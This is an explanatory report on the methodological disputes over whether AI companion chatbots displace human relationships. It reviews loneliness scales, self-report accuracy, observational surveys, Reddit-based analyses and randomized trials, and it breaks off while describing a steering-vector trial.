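# Measuring whether AI companions displace human relationships: the disputes over method

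## What displacement means and how researchers measure it

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build products for this purpose. Replika, which launched in 2017, had about 30 million users by 2024, according to *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Character.AI lets people talk with simulated characters, including ones they have written themselves. People also use general assistants such as ChatGPT as companions. Researchers disagree about whether people who confide in a chatbot end up seeing less of other people, and much of the disagreement is about what the studies measure, who takes part in them and what they compare.

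Under the displacement hypothesis, people give a chatbot time and confidences that they would otherwise have given to friends and family. Under the competing stimulation hypothesis, chatbot use leads to more human contact, for instance because a shy person practises a conversation and then has it. One of the 18 companion users whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed did something similar. His conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, so he tried out what he wanted to say on a fictional character who resembled her.

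Researchers had the same argument about the internet in the 1990s. Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and an internet connection and followed them through their first year or two online. *Internet paradox* (1998) reported on 169 people in 73 households. Heavier internet users talked less with their families, their social circles shrank, and they became lonelier and more depressed, even though they used the internet largely to communicate. According to a reference work from ABC-CLIO, the proposed mechanism was that online talk replaced face-to-face talk and did less to build closeness. Participants came to feel closer to someone by spending time with them face to face, but not by emailing them.

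The same group went back to 208 of the original participants and reported in 2002, in *Internet Paradox Revisited*, that the negative effects had dissipated. According to a chapter adapted from that article, by Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, only the rise in stress persisted. In a new sample of people who had just bought a computer or a television, heavier internet use was associated with growing social circles and more face-to-face contact. Extraverts gained most, and introverts who used the internet more tended to become lonelier. The team called this pattern "rich get richer" and contrasted it with a "social compensation" hypothesis, under which isolated people should benefit most.

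Kiesler and colleagues could not tell whether their participants had changed or the internet had, since far more of the participants' friends were online by 1998. If the internet had changed, the precedent is less reassuring for AI companions, because email put people in touch with friends and a companion does not. Any stimulation of human relationships would have to work less directly, for example by giving users practice or confidence.

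### A comparison with what would have happened

In this report, displacement means a fall in contact or closeness with other people that would not have happened without the chatbot. Most of the difficulty in measuring it comes from having to show that the fall would not have happened anyway.

A hypothetical user, Marta, spends ten hours a week with friends and family in January and scores 8 on a loneliness scale that runs from 3 to 9. In February she starts talking to an AI companion every evening. By June she scores 5 and spends six hours a week with other people. Both her loneliness and her social contact have fallen. This can happen because loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants, and that feeling can ease even when a person sees fewer people.

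Has the chatbot displaced anything? The four lost hours do not settle it. Perhaps Marta's closest friend moved abroad in March, and without the chatbot she would have been down to six hours anyway. Then displacement is zero. If she would otherwise have joined a running club and kept up nine hours, it is three hours a week. And if she would have withdrawn to four hours, the chatbot has added two, which makes her a case of stimulation even though she sees less of people than she did in January. In general:

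displacement = contact in June without the chatbot − contact in June with it

Researchers can't observe the same person both using and not using a product over the same period. They usually compare users with similar people who don't use it, but it is hard to keep the comparison group from starting. In its second study, Kraut's team offered free internet service to a random half of a group of computer buyers. Within six months, 94% of those offered the service had internet access, but so did 84% of the other half, who had got it on their own. The team gave up the experiment and pooled the two groups.

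An easier method is to ask users to compare their social lives with and without the chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a pop-up survey of ChatGPT users that ended with a question on how their desire to interact with others had changed with use. To answer, respondents have to guess how much they would have wanted company without ChatGPT, and their answers don't show how much company they actually have. The researchers warned that survey answers may reflect self-perception more than behaviour, and they paired the survey with an analysis of conversations.

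### Loneliness scales and contact scales

Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which dates from the late 1970s. In the full version, respondents rate how often each of twenty items applies to them on a four-point scale. Researchers reverse the scores of the positively worded items and add up all the scores, for a total between 20 and 80. A common short form has eight items and runs from 8 to 32. It includes "I lack companionship", "I feel left out" and, reverse-scored, "I can find companionship when I want it". In the three-item form, made for large surveys, respondents rate how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others, from 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often). The companion users Yuan and colleagues interviewed averaged a little over 2 on each item.

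Researchers also adapt the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare directly. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, gave 666 users in China six items from the scale and had them rate their agreement on seven levels instead of reporting how often they felt each way. No version of the scale measures behaviour, so a respondent's score doesn't show how many people she saw last week.

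Some surveys measure loneliness with a single question, such as "How often do you feel lonely?" This takes seconds to answer, but if someone misreads the question, there are no other answers to offset the error, and people who find the word embarrassing can deny feeling lonely. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI and averaged one loneliness item with five others on life satisfaction, mood, support and belonging. A change in this kind of average doesn't necessarily mean that loneliness has changed.

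The Lubben Social Network Scale comes closer to measuring contact. On its six-item form, respondents report, separately for relatives and friends, how many they see or hear from at least monthly, how many they could call on for help, and how many they can talk to about private matters. Zhang and colleagues kept only the two items on private matters, which measure how many confidants a person has and gave scores from 2 to 12 with an average of 5.73. Marta could stop phoning all her confidants and still count them truthfully, so her score may hardly change over a few weeks. Some users may also count their chatbot as a friend unless the instructions rule it out, since 51% of users in the same survey described theirs in terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner".

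Reported time with others is the most direct measure of displacement. Liu and colleagues asked users how many days a week they met family or friends face to face; 11.6% said none, and 21.2% said every day or almost every day. This measure counts a day with a five-minute chat on the stairs the same as a day with a long dinner. Asking about hours would distinguish the two, but hours are harder to remember.

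Experience sampling removes most of the need to rely on memory. Participants' phones prompt them several times a day to record who they are with and how they feel. At least one deactivation experiment, in which researchers pay existing users to stop using a product for a time, has used this method. But it records only moments, so it can miss the one long conversation of the week. People may well also ignore a prompt because they are enjoying someone's company, which would make the records understate contact.

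The choice among these instruments can change the result. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, for example, got different answers from two measures. Sometimes displacement is only one part of a broader score. Liu and colleagues made displacement of offline communication one of six indicators of "problematic emotional dependence", along with others such as distress and impaired control, so a high score may not mean that someone is seeing less of people. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 publications and concluded that the many new scales for AI dependence and attachment do not measure one stable construct. Some cover loss of control, while others cover delegated thinking, emotional closeness or social substitution.

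### Does the chatbot count as company?

Suppose a questionnaire asks Marta, who uses a companion chatbot, how often she lacks companionship. She answers "often" in January and "hardly ever" in June. The question's writers could assume that companionship came from people, or perhaps pets. Marta has to decide for herself whether the chatbot counts, and researchers can't tell from her answers what she decided.

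Her new answer could reflect relief, if the evening conversations calm her, she feels understood, and her friendships are unchanged or a little easier. It could also reflect replacement, if she now counts the chatbot as a companion and has let some friendships lapse. The score is the same in both cases. Other items on the eight-item form vary in how open they are to this ambiguity. "I can find companionship when I want it" becomes literally true for anyone with a chatbot available at any hour. "People are around me but not with me" is less ambiguous because it mentions people.

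Loneliness can also fall because a person wants less connection. Liu and colleagues define loneliness as a perceived gap between the social connection a person wants and the connection she has, so wanting less narrows the gap. One of Yuan and colleagues' interviewees no longer saw the need for a circle of friends: "I feel like Replika is enough for me." The same person had tried to put human connection first but kept ending up in bed, chatting with Replika. A researcher using a loneliness scale could count someone like this as a success.

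Loneliness is a feeling, so a lower loneliness score is correct if a user feels less lonely, whatever the cause. That seems to make the score suitable for studying whether AI companions ease distress. It doesn't show whether they displace human relationships, because the score can fall whether a user's contact with other people rises, falls or stays the same. Researchers could fix this with little effort by asking separately about companionship from people and from chatbots, and by also measuring human contact.

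### How well reports match logs

Most of these studies also rely on users' own estimates of how much they use a chatbot. For older media, researchers have checked such estimates against logs many times. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled 66 comparisons from 44 studies, most of them about phones, and found a correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged use, which means the two share about 14% of their variance. The average report fell within 5% of the average log in only 3 of 49 comparisons; it was too high in 23 and too low in 23. Questionnaires on "problematic" use had an even weaker correlation with logged use, at 0.25.

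There is less evidence on how accurately people report their chatbot use, and accuracy seems to depend on the question. Whether someone used AI at all seems easy to report. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), permission to use AI raised the share of students who used it by 65.9 percentage points according to ChatGPT account records and by 60.9 points according to the students. Voncken (2025), in the Delft master's thesis *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, concluded that surveys give a workable signal for "how much" people use ChatGPT but easily miss short exchanges. However, the thesis compared groups rather than matching each person's answers to their logs, so large individual errors could have cancelled out. People also fail to predict small uses. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), 54% of participants used AI to find another word for "enjoy",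 though almost nobody had expected to use it for that task.

People often misreport what they use a chatbot for. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people to rank the roles they gave to AI in personal matters, then classified the 140,834 messages these people had donated. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent role. Having the AI make a decision ranked fourth in the self-reports but first in the messages. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, yet 92.9% of those who shared chats had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. The second figure counts people with only one such conversation, may include role-play, and comes from chats the donors chose to share. Even so, a study that relies on people's own accounts to sort them into "companion users" and "others"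 probably puts many in the wrong group.

How much harm such errors do depends on their kind. Random error, where people guess too high or too low with no pattern, weakens associations. If chatbot hours are the predictor, then

estimated slope = true slope × (variance of true hours ÷ variance of reported hours)

When random error makes up half the variance in reported chatbot hours, the estimated slope between those hours and human contact is half its true size, and a small study may miss the link. A survey that finds no displacement is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Random error in reported human contact, the outcome, makes the estimated slope less precise but does not shrink it.

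Systematic error can create an apparent link between loneliness and chatbot use where none exists. Suppose lonely and contented users both chat for an hour a day, but the lonely ones, who worry about the habit, report ninety minutes and the others forty-five. The survey would show lonely people using chatbots twice as much. If the lonely users under-reported out of embarrassment instead, the error would run the other way. Its direction can also depend on how the question is worded. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites earlier work in which Facebook users overestimated their time on the site but underestimated their visits. Parry and colleagues leave open which kind of error dominates, but they lean towards systematic error because several studies found that accuracy varied with how much people used a medium, and one found that it varied with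 their well-being.

Logs would repair only half of the comparison anyway. A company's servers hold no record of whom its users had dinner with.

### Reddit posts in place of questionnaires

Yuan and colleagues, in a study led from Aalto University in Finland, based their main analysis on what people had written unprompted on Reddit rather than on questionnaires. They found users who mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the largest Replika forum, took each user's first post in a Replika forum as the starting date, and collected everything the person had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

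The researchers compared Replika users with three other groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, people who posted in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted in two general forums, on films and on cute animals, and had not posted about AI assistants. To make the groups similar, they used a model to estimate each person's propensity score, which is how likely that person was to be a Replika user given their earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress. They then compared people with similar scores. This left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 people in the voice-assistant group, and between 5,849 and 6,770 in each of the other two groups. A second analysis, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users.

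All the measures were based on users' language or posting activity. The team used word lists to calculate the share of emotional and social words. To detect loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts, it used classifiers, which are programs trained on posts from forums such as r/lonely to flag similar language. They were about 90% accurate in tests. Loneliness language was 63% to 106% higher among Replika users, depending on the comparison group. The difference-in-differences estimates also showed a rise relative to all three groups, but it was small in absolute terms, at 0.44 to 0.58 (apparently percentage points of a user's posts). Language suggestive of suicidal thoughts also rose, as did the use of words about other people and relationships. The increase in social words could be read as evidence of stimulation.

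Spontaneous posts are free of recall error, and a full year of them from before the starting date is more than most surveys have. But they don't measure how much contact people have with each other. A person can write about loneliness because she has fewer friends, or because she has just joined a forum where people discuss loneliness, as every Replika user in the sample did at the starting date. Classifier errors also distort the counts. If 20 posts in 1,000 are about loneliness and a program misclassifies 10% of posts of either kind, it will flag 18 posts correctly and 98 wrongly. The same errors occur in the comparison groups and partly cancel, but not if Replika users have moved to topics that the program tends to misclassify.

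Posting frequency was the closest thing to a measure of social activity, and the result depended on the comparison group. In the difference-in-differences estimates, posting fell relative to the chatbot and general forums but rose relative to the voice-assistant forums. Even a clear drop in posting would not establish that people socialized less, because someone who posts less on Reddit may be spending that time with friends.

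The paper nonetheless describes a narrower range of topics as a sign of "reduced outreach toward human ties", though vocabulary is weak evidence for that conclusion. Co-author Talayeh Aledavood went further in *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, an announcement from HIIT, a Helsinki computing institute: "Over time, people stop reaching out." Some of the 18 interviews support this. The Reddit data cannot, and the paper states that its observational design does not establish causality.

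### Moves from a chatbot to a person

A direct test would track whether people who confide in a chatbot then call a friend, see a doctor, or seek no further help. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence in *General-Purpose LLM Chatbots as Informal Step-0 Support*, a preprint submitted to the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, which stopped considering it in May 2026. They screened 5,302 records, last searching in June 2025, and found eight studies suitable for meta-analysis. Four experimental or intervention studies, with 174 participants in total, showed a large gain in "social connectedness", which covered loneliness, perceived support, communication and empathy, but the size of the gain depended heavily on individual studies. Four cross-sectional surveys, with 3,325 participants, showed no clear association, and their results varied so widely that the average means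 little. None of the eight studies measured whether people sought help from anyone else or moved from the chatbot to human support.

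## Why surveys cannot easily separate cause from self-selection

Even a perfect measure of human contact would not show why some people have less of it than others. People choose whether to use an AI companion, and those who do may already differ from people who don't, which researchers call self-selection. A common result is reverse causation, in which loneliness leads people to chatbots and researchers then find that chatbot users are lonely.

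### Surveys that point opposite ways

Zhang and colleagues published their survey of Character.AI users in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. People who gave companionship as their main reason for chatting had lower well-being than those who gave another main reason. The coefficient was −0.48 after adjustment for age, gender, relationship status, and length and intensity of use. It was also negative when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions of their chatbots (−0.32) or from donated chats (−0.27). But more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being (0.27).

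*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) reports a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. In the previous three months, 168 of them had used a chatbot for company, reassurance or a chat about their day. These users were less lonely than the others by 1.175 points on a 3-to-9 scale, after the researchers adjusted for income, health, living alone, confidence with apps and other circumstances. The gap was 1.61 points for people with few human ties (the lower quartile) and 0.67 for people with many (the upper quartile).

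Self-selection alone could make chatbots look harmful or helpful. Suppose chatbots have no effect on anyone's loneliness, and a survey covers 1,000 people, half with a loneliness score of 7 and half with a score of 4. If 30% of the lonelier group and 10% of the other group take up a companion, users average 6.25 and non-users 5.31, so chatbots appear to increase loneliness by nearly a point. If the percentages are reversed, chatbots appear to reduce it by the same amount.

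Isolated people could plausibly be either more or less likely than others to take up AI companions. The Character.AI users with fewer confidants were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using it and more willing to disclose personal matters to a chatbot. But an older person in Guangzhou may need some curiosity and energy to start talking to an app, or a grandchild who installs it. The users there were also better educated, with 17.9% having no more than primary schooling, against 31.3% of non-users. Chen and colleagues adjusted for education but acknowledged that they could not remove differences in earlier loneliness or motives for adopting AI.

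Surveys can also miss people who have stopped using a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues admitted only people who had used Character.AI for over a month and had talked to at least three chatbots. This excludes anyone who felt worse and left within the month, as well as anyone who soon made friends and lost interest.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues compared users with non-users, while Zhang and colleagues compared users with one another. Among the Guangzhou users, each extra point on a five-point index of emotional dependence was associated with a loneliness score 0.752 points higher, which fits the Character.AI result. In a survey of 404 regular companion users by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did.

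Statistical adjustment can't separate cause from self-selection without an assumption about what causes what. When Zhang and colleagues held the number of confidants constant instead of the intensity of use, the coefficient for companionship was only −0.22. That adjustment is right if having few confidants leads people to AI companions, but if using companions leaves people with fewer confidants, it removes the displacement researchers are looking for.

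Another of their results fits two opposite explanations. People with more confidants had higher well-being, but this association was weaker among intensive users (an interaction of −0.11). The researchers took this as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of human relationships. But the same interaction also means that intensive use was associated with higher well-being especially among people with few confidants, as one would expect if chatbots made up for missing company.

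In *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), Stanford HAI warned of a "vicious circle" in which isolated people turn to companions, see less of others and become even lonelier. In their paper, the Stanford researchers state that a survey taken at a single point in time can't establish causality. To detect such a circle, they would have to follow people over time.

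### Four surveys in a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four Western countries over 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys and 979 answered all of them. At any one time, 26% to 30% reported using chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

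Researchers often analyse such data with a cross-lagged model, which predicts each variable from the earlier values of both:

loneliness now = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use

chatbot use now = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier loneliness

The coefficients a and c measure how stable loneliness and chatbot use are. If b is positive, heavier use tends to come before a rise in loneliness. A positive d means the reverse, that loneliness tends to come before a rise in use, and b and d can both be positive at once.

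When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later use. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that a person's general sense of connection is part of a stable self-image that chatbots would hardly change within a year. That is plausible, but a non-significant result doesn't show that the effect is zero, or even that it is smaller than the effect on isolation. Neither measure counts hours spent with people.

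A basic cross-lagged model also blends two kinds of difference. Marta, the companion user from the earlier example, may be consistently lonelier than her brother and also chat more than he does. This between-person difference is little evidence of what would happen if she chatted less. A within-person difference compares Marta with herself, such as whether she is lonelier than usual after months in which she chats more than usual. Some newer cross-lagged models estimate each person's average and analyse only the departures from it.

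Within-person analysis removes the effect of lasting differences between people, but not of events that change someone's loneliness and chatbot use together. Folk and Dunn therefore asked about breakups, relocations, new relationships and parenthood. These events did not predict more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain its link with loneliness. Gradually worsening depression still might. Folk and Dunn urged caution because their analyses were exploratory. Researchers who have not fixed their analysis in advance can try several measures and models, and some of these may show a link by chance.

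Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, obtained a more favourable result for loneliness from a basic cross-lagged model. Hu surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third, although feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social interaction. But Hu measured how supported students felt rather than how much they chatted, so a student who chatted for hours without being helped could still score low.

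### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing displacement itself. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. They proposed a "social displacement pathway" in which people who engage more with chatbots spend less time with others and have lower well-being as a result. Consistent with this, less in-person contact was associated with more intensive chatbot use (−0.17), companionship use (−0.14) and self-disclosure (−0.15). More contact was associated with higher well-being (0.14 to 0.15).

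However, the team asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, a year into the study. The link between chatbot use and contact therefore comes from answers given at the same time, and nobody knows whether the heavy users' contact had fallen. The single question about contact covered time with classmates and coworkers as well as friends and family. Someone who had lost a job would report less contact, have more time to use the chatbot and probably feel worse, even if the chatbot had not displaced any contact.

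The abstract also overstates the pathway when it describes the links with well-being as "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction". For intensity of use, the indirect association through in-person contact was −0.02 and the direct association was −0.06. On these estimates, contact accounts for between a quarter and a third of the total, although the direct association was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

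Zhang and colleagues checked whether the timing of their measurements mattered by simulating chatbot use at points between the two surveys. The link between use and well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start of the year, a pattern that reverse causation would also produce.

The study lost 62.9% of its participants, mostly because 59.54% of the original sample were no longer active on Prolific, the recruitment platform, and the team could not contact them. Those who returned still differed from the original sample. They had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use, and 51.9% were single, compared with 40.6% of the original sample. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but part of that drop came from the change in who responded.

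To correct for dropout between surveys, the researchers used a Heckman correction. They estimated how likely each person was to return, given their answers in the first survey and the number of tasks they had completed on Prolific. From this probability they calculated the inverse Mills ratio, which is larger for people who were unlikely to return, and added it to their regressions. It stands in for unmeasured traits that may have brought such people back. The method is most reliable when some variable affects whether people return but has no separate link to the outcome. Here that variable is the number of completed tasks. Someone who does thousands of paid online tasks may well spend more time at home than most people, in which case the variable does not meet this condition.

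### A trial that did not assign the minutes

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) ran a randomized trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

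On average, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialized slightly less. Because every arm of the study had a chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change. They noted that holidays or the season might explain both.

The study also did not randomly assign how long participants talked. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, with individual averages from about 1 to 28 minutes. Adjusted for starting scores, those who talked longer ended up lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03), socialized less (−0.05), and scored higher on emotional dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04). These associations are as vulnerable to self-selection as survey findings. Talking time was also recorded over the same four weeks in which the outcomes developed, so someone whose friend moved away in the second week could have become lonelier first and then talked more.

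The abstract of March 2025 also reported effects of the assigned conditions. Voice seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, though not at high levels of use, and personal topics slightly increased loneliness. A revised abstract, published as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the conditions. It still reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the trial did not randomize how much people used it.

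The original analysis compared the arms while holding minutes of use constant, which may have distorted the results because the arms themselves affected the minutes. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.35. Someone who spends six minutes a day on text is therefore unusually keen, whereas six minutes is about average with the engaging voice. Comparing these two people undoes some of the balance that randomization created.

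### Two ways to account for where people started

Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, objected that lonelier participants may simply have talked more. They argued that Fang's team should have analysed change scores (each person's final score minus their starting score) instead of final scores adjusted for the baseline. They are right about the risk of self-selection, but their example doesn't support using change scores.

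In the example, a man called Jonny starts with the highest possible loneliness score, 32, and ends at 22. Ophir and colleagues argue that the analysis would still link his chatbot use to a high final score and not to his improvement. But the regression includes his starting score. Participants in the trial started at about 18 on average, and the coefficient for baseline loneliness was 0.88, so the model would predict a final score of about 30 for Jonny, eight points above his actual score. If he was a heavy user, his case would make the chatbot look better.

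Whether change scores are safer depends on why people use the chatbot. Suppose that it has no effect at all. Each person has a stable level of loneliness, with a variance of 1, and every measurement adds passing moods and errors with a variance of 0.25. The scale's reliability is then 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, which is also the correlation between the first and last scores. With all variables in standard deviations, the two methods estimate the effect of use as follows:

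adjusted for baseline = (r_last − 0.8 × r_first) ÷ (1 − r_first²)

change scores = r_last − r_first

Here r_first and r_last are the correlations of chatbot use with the first and last loneliness scores. A positive result means apparent harm.

| Why people use the chatbot | r_first | r_last | Adjusted for baseline | Change scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are lonely in general (correlation of 0.3 with stable loneliness) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0 |
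| They feel lonely at the start (correlation of 0.3 with the first score) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 | −0.06 |

When generally lonely people chat more, adjusting for baseline loneliness makes chatting falsely appear to increase loneliness by about 0.06 standard deviations. A single score measures a person's usual loneliness imperfectly, so among people with the same starting score, heavier users still tend to be somewhat lonelier in general, and their final scores reflect this. Comparing changes in each person's score gives the right answer in this case.

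When people chat more because of how they feel at the start, including a passing bad spell, change scores produce a false benefit of the same size. The bad spell would have ended anyway, but change scores count the recovery as an effect of the chatbot. In this case, adjusting for the baseline gives the right answer. Researchers who don't know which kind of user they have can't safely rely on either method.

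An error of this size could account for much of what Fang's team found. Their baseline coefficient of 0.88 suggests that loneliness scores were more stable in the trial than in the example, which used 0.8. If we substitute 0.88 and keep the correlation of 0.3 between use and stable loneliness, the error produces an apparent harm of about 0.03 points on their four-point scale, which matches the reported coefficient. The drop in socializing is harder to explain this way because it would require a correlation of about 0.4. Both correlations are assumptions, so the calculation shows only that the loneliness finding could arise even if the chatbot had no effect.

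The false harm grows as measurement gets noisier, reaching 0.10 at a reliability of 0.6. This is a reason for caution about effects that appear on a single question but not on a longer scale, unless the analysis separates out lasting differences between people. If generally contented students find chatbots more supportive, a basic cross-lagged model like Hu's will instead show a false benefit.

Ophir and colleagues prefer to emphasize that participants became less lonely on average, but that finding is even weaker because it has no comparison group. They also doubt that five minutes of chat a day could make anyone lonelier, but five minutes seems no more likely to cure loneliness. Their recommendation that future trials assign the amount of use at random is sounder, because researchers would no longer have to guess why some people talk to the chatbot more than others.

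## What randomized experiments compare, and for how long

When chance decides who uses a chatbot, lonely people are equally likely to end up in either group, and so are people with circumstances no survey could have adjusted for, such as a closest friend who is about to move abroad. In a large enough trial, the groups therefore start out alike on average. If few people drop out, a later difference between the groups comes from what the researchers asked them to do.

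The result still depends on what the comparison group did. Some trials have people start using a chatbot, some give everyone a chatbot and vary how warm it is, and one had established users stop. These designs can give different results. Marta, the companion user from the earlier example, might lose no human contact in her first month with a chatbot. If her friendships lapsed over the following two years, giving up the chatbot for two weeks might not bring any of them back.

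### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 6.8 points after the chatbot, 7.1 after the human conversation and 3.1 after YouTube. It rose by 4.9 points among people who did nothing. The chatbot's benefit was therefore 11.7 points compared with doing nothing, 3.7 compared with watching YouTube, and about zero compared with talking to a person.

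Sitting alone without a phone made people lonelier, so almost any activity would seem helpful by comparison. YouTube is a fairer comparison, but the evidence that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than YouTube did is weak. The fall in loneliness was significant after the chatbot and not quite significant after YouTube (p = 0.064), which doesn't show that the two differ. The reported means and test statistics imply a standard error of about 2.4 for the 3.7-point gap, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

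A fifth group talked to a chatbot after being told it was a person. The researchers analysed only the 37% who believed this, so membership in the analysed group was no longer random. They also excluded 305 of the 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, though the results held when these people were included.

In a second experiment, participants chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only filled in a short daily survey. According to the website UX Tigers, loneliness fell by 10 points in the control group too, so about 7 points of the chatbot group's drop can be attributed to the chatbot. The researchers thought the daily questions might have made people in the control group feel cared about.

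The working paper version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* stated in its abstract that an AI companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The abstract published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* (2026) instead described "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". The new wording is more accurate, since someone can feel better after every session and still be no less lonely at the end of the month.

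### Weeks of daily chatting

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) looked for effects that last beyond a session. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both tasks involve typing alone at a screen, so a difference between the groups would be due to the conversation. But ten minutes of Wordle takes as much time away from friends as ten minutes of Replika, so the trial could not detect displacement through lost time.

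Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, satisfaction with their social lives, or how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire to connect on days 7 and 14 (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), but not on day 21. This could be a sign of stimulation, but people might also agree with scale items such as "I want or need company right now" because they lack company. The difference could also be due to chance, since the study measured five outcomes several times.

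Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things. Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had more impact on their relationships (a correlation of 0.52). But the experiment randomized only who used Replika, and people who wanted more connection at the start were more likely to see it as humanlike. Word-game players who saw the games as humanlike also reported more impact (0.33), which suggests that some people give higher ratings in general. The researchers wrote that their finding "may be cause for concern", yet users who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to describe its impact as more helpful.

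According to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues there had 296 first-semester students spend two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam improved students' mood right afterward, but after two weeks they were as lonely as the journal writers.

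Metko, who summarized the study for the newsletter BrainPost, reports that the paired students met in person at the start. That meeting, or the prospect of another one on campus, may have helped as much as the texting. For a housebound person with nobody to text, the comparison between the chatbot and the journal is more relevant, and it showed no detectable difference. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, cautioned that more isolated people, such as some older adults, might still benefit from a chatbot.

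The largest trial also measured time with other people. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The people asked to chat became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot group also spent less time in person with friends and family. This is the most direct experimental evidence so far that starting to confide in a chatbot displaces human contact.

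It is less clear that the chatbot was responsible. The chatbot group had to talk about their feelings, goals and concerns every day, and the control group had no such task. Dwelling on problems might make people withdraw even if they did it in a notebook. The analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), had listed rumination as a possible mechanism. A control group that journaled about the same subjects would have helped to separate the two explanations.

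### Warmer and colder chatbots

The trial by Fang and colleagues had no arm without a chatbot, so it could compare only different ways of chatting. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a larger trial of this kind. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to or subtracted from a language model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Adding the vector made the chatbot joke, express emotions and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant. The team randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings for four weeks, with a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday.

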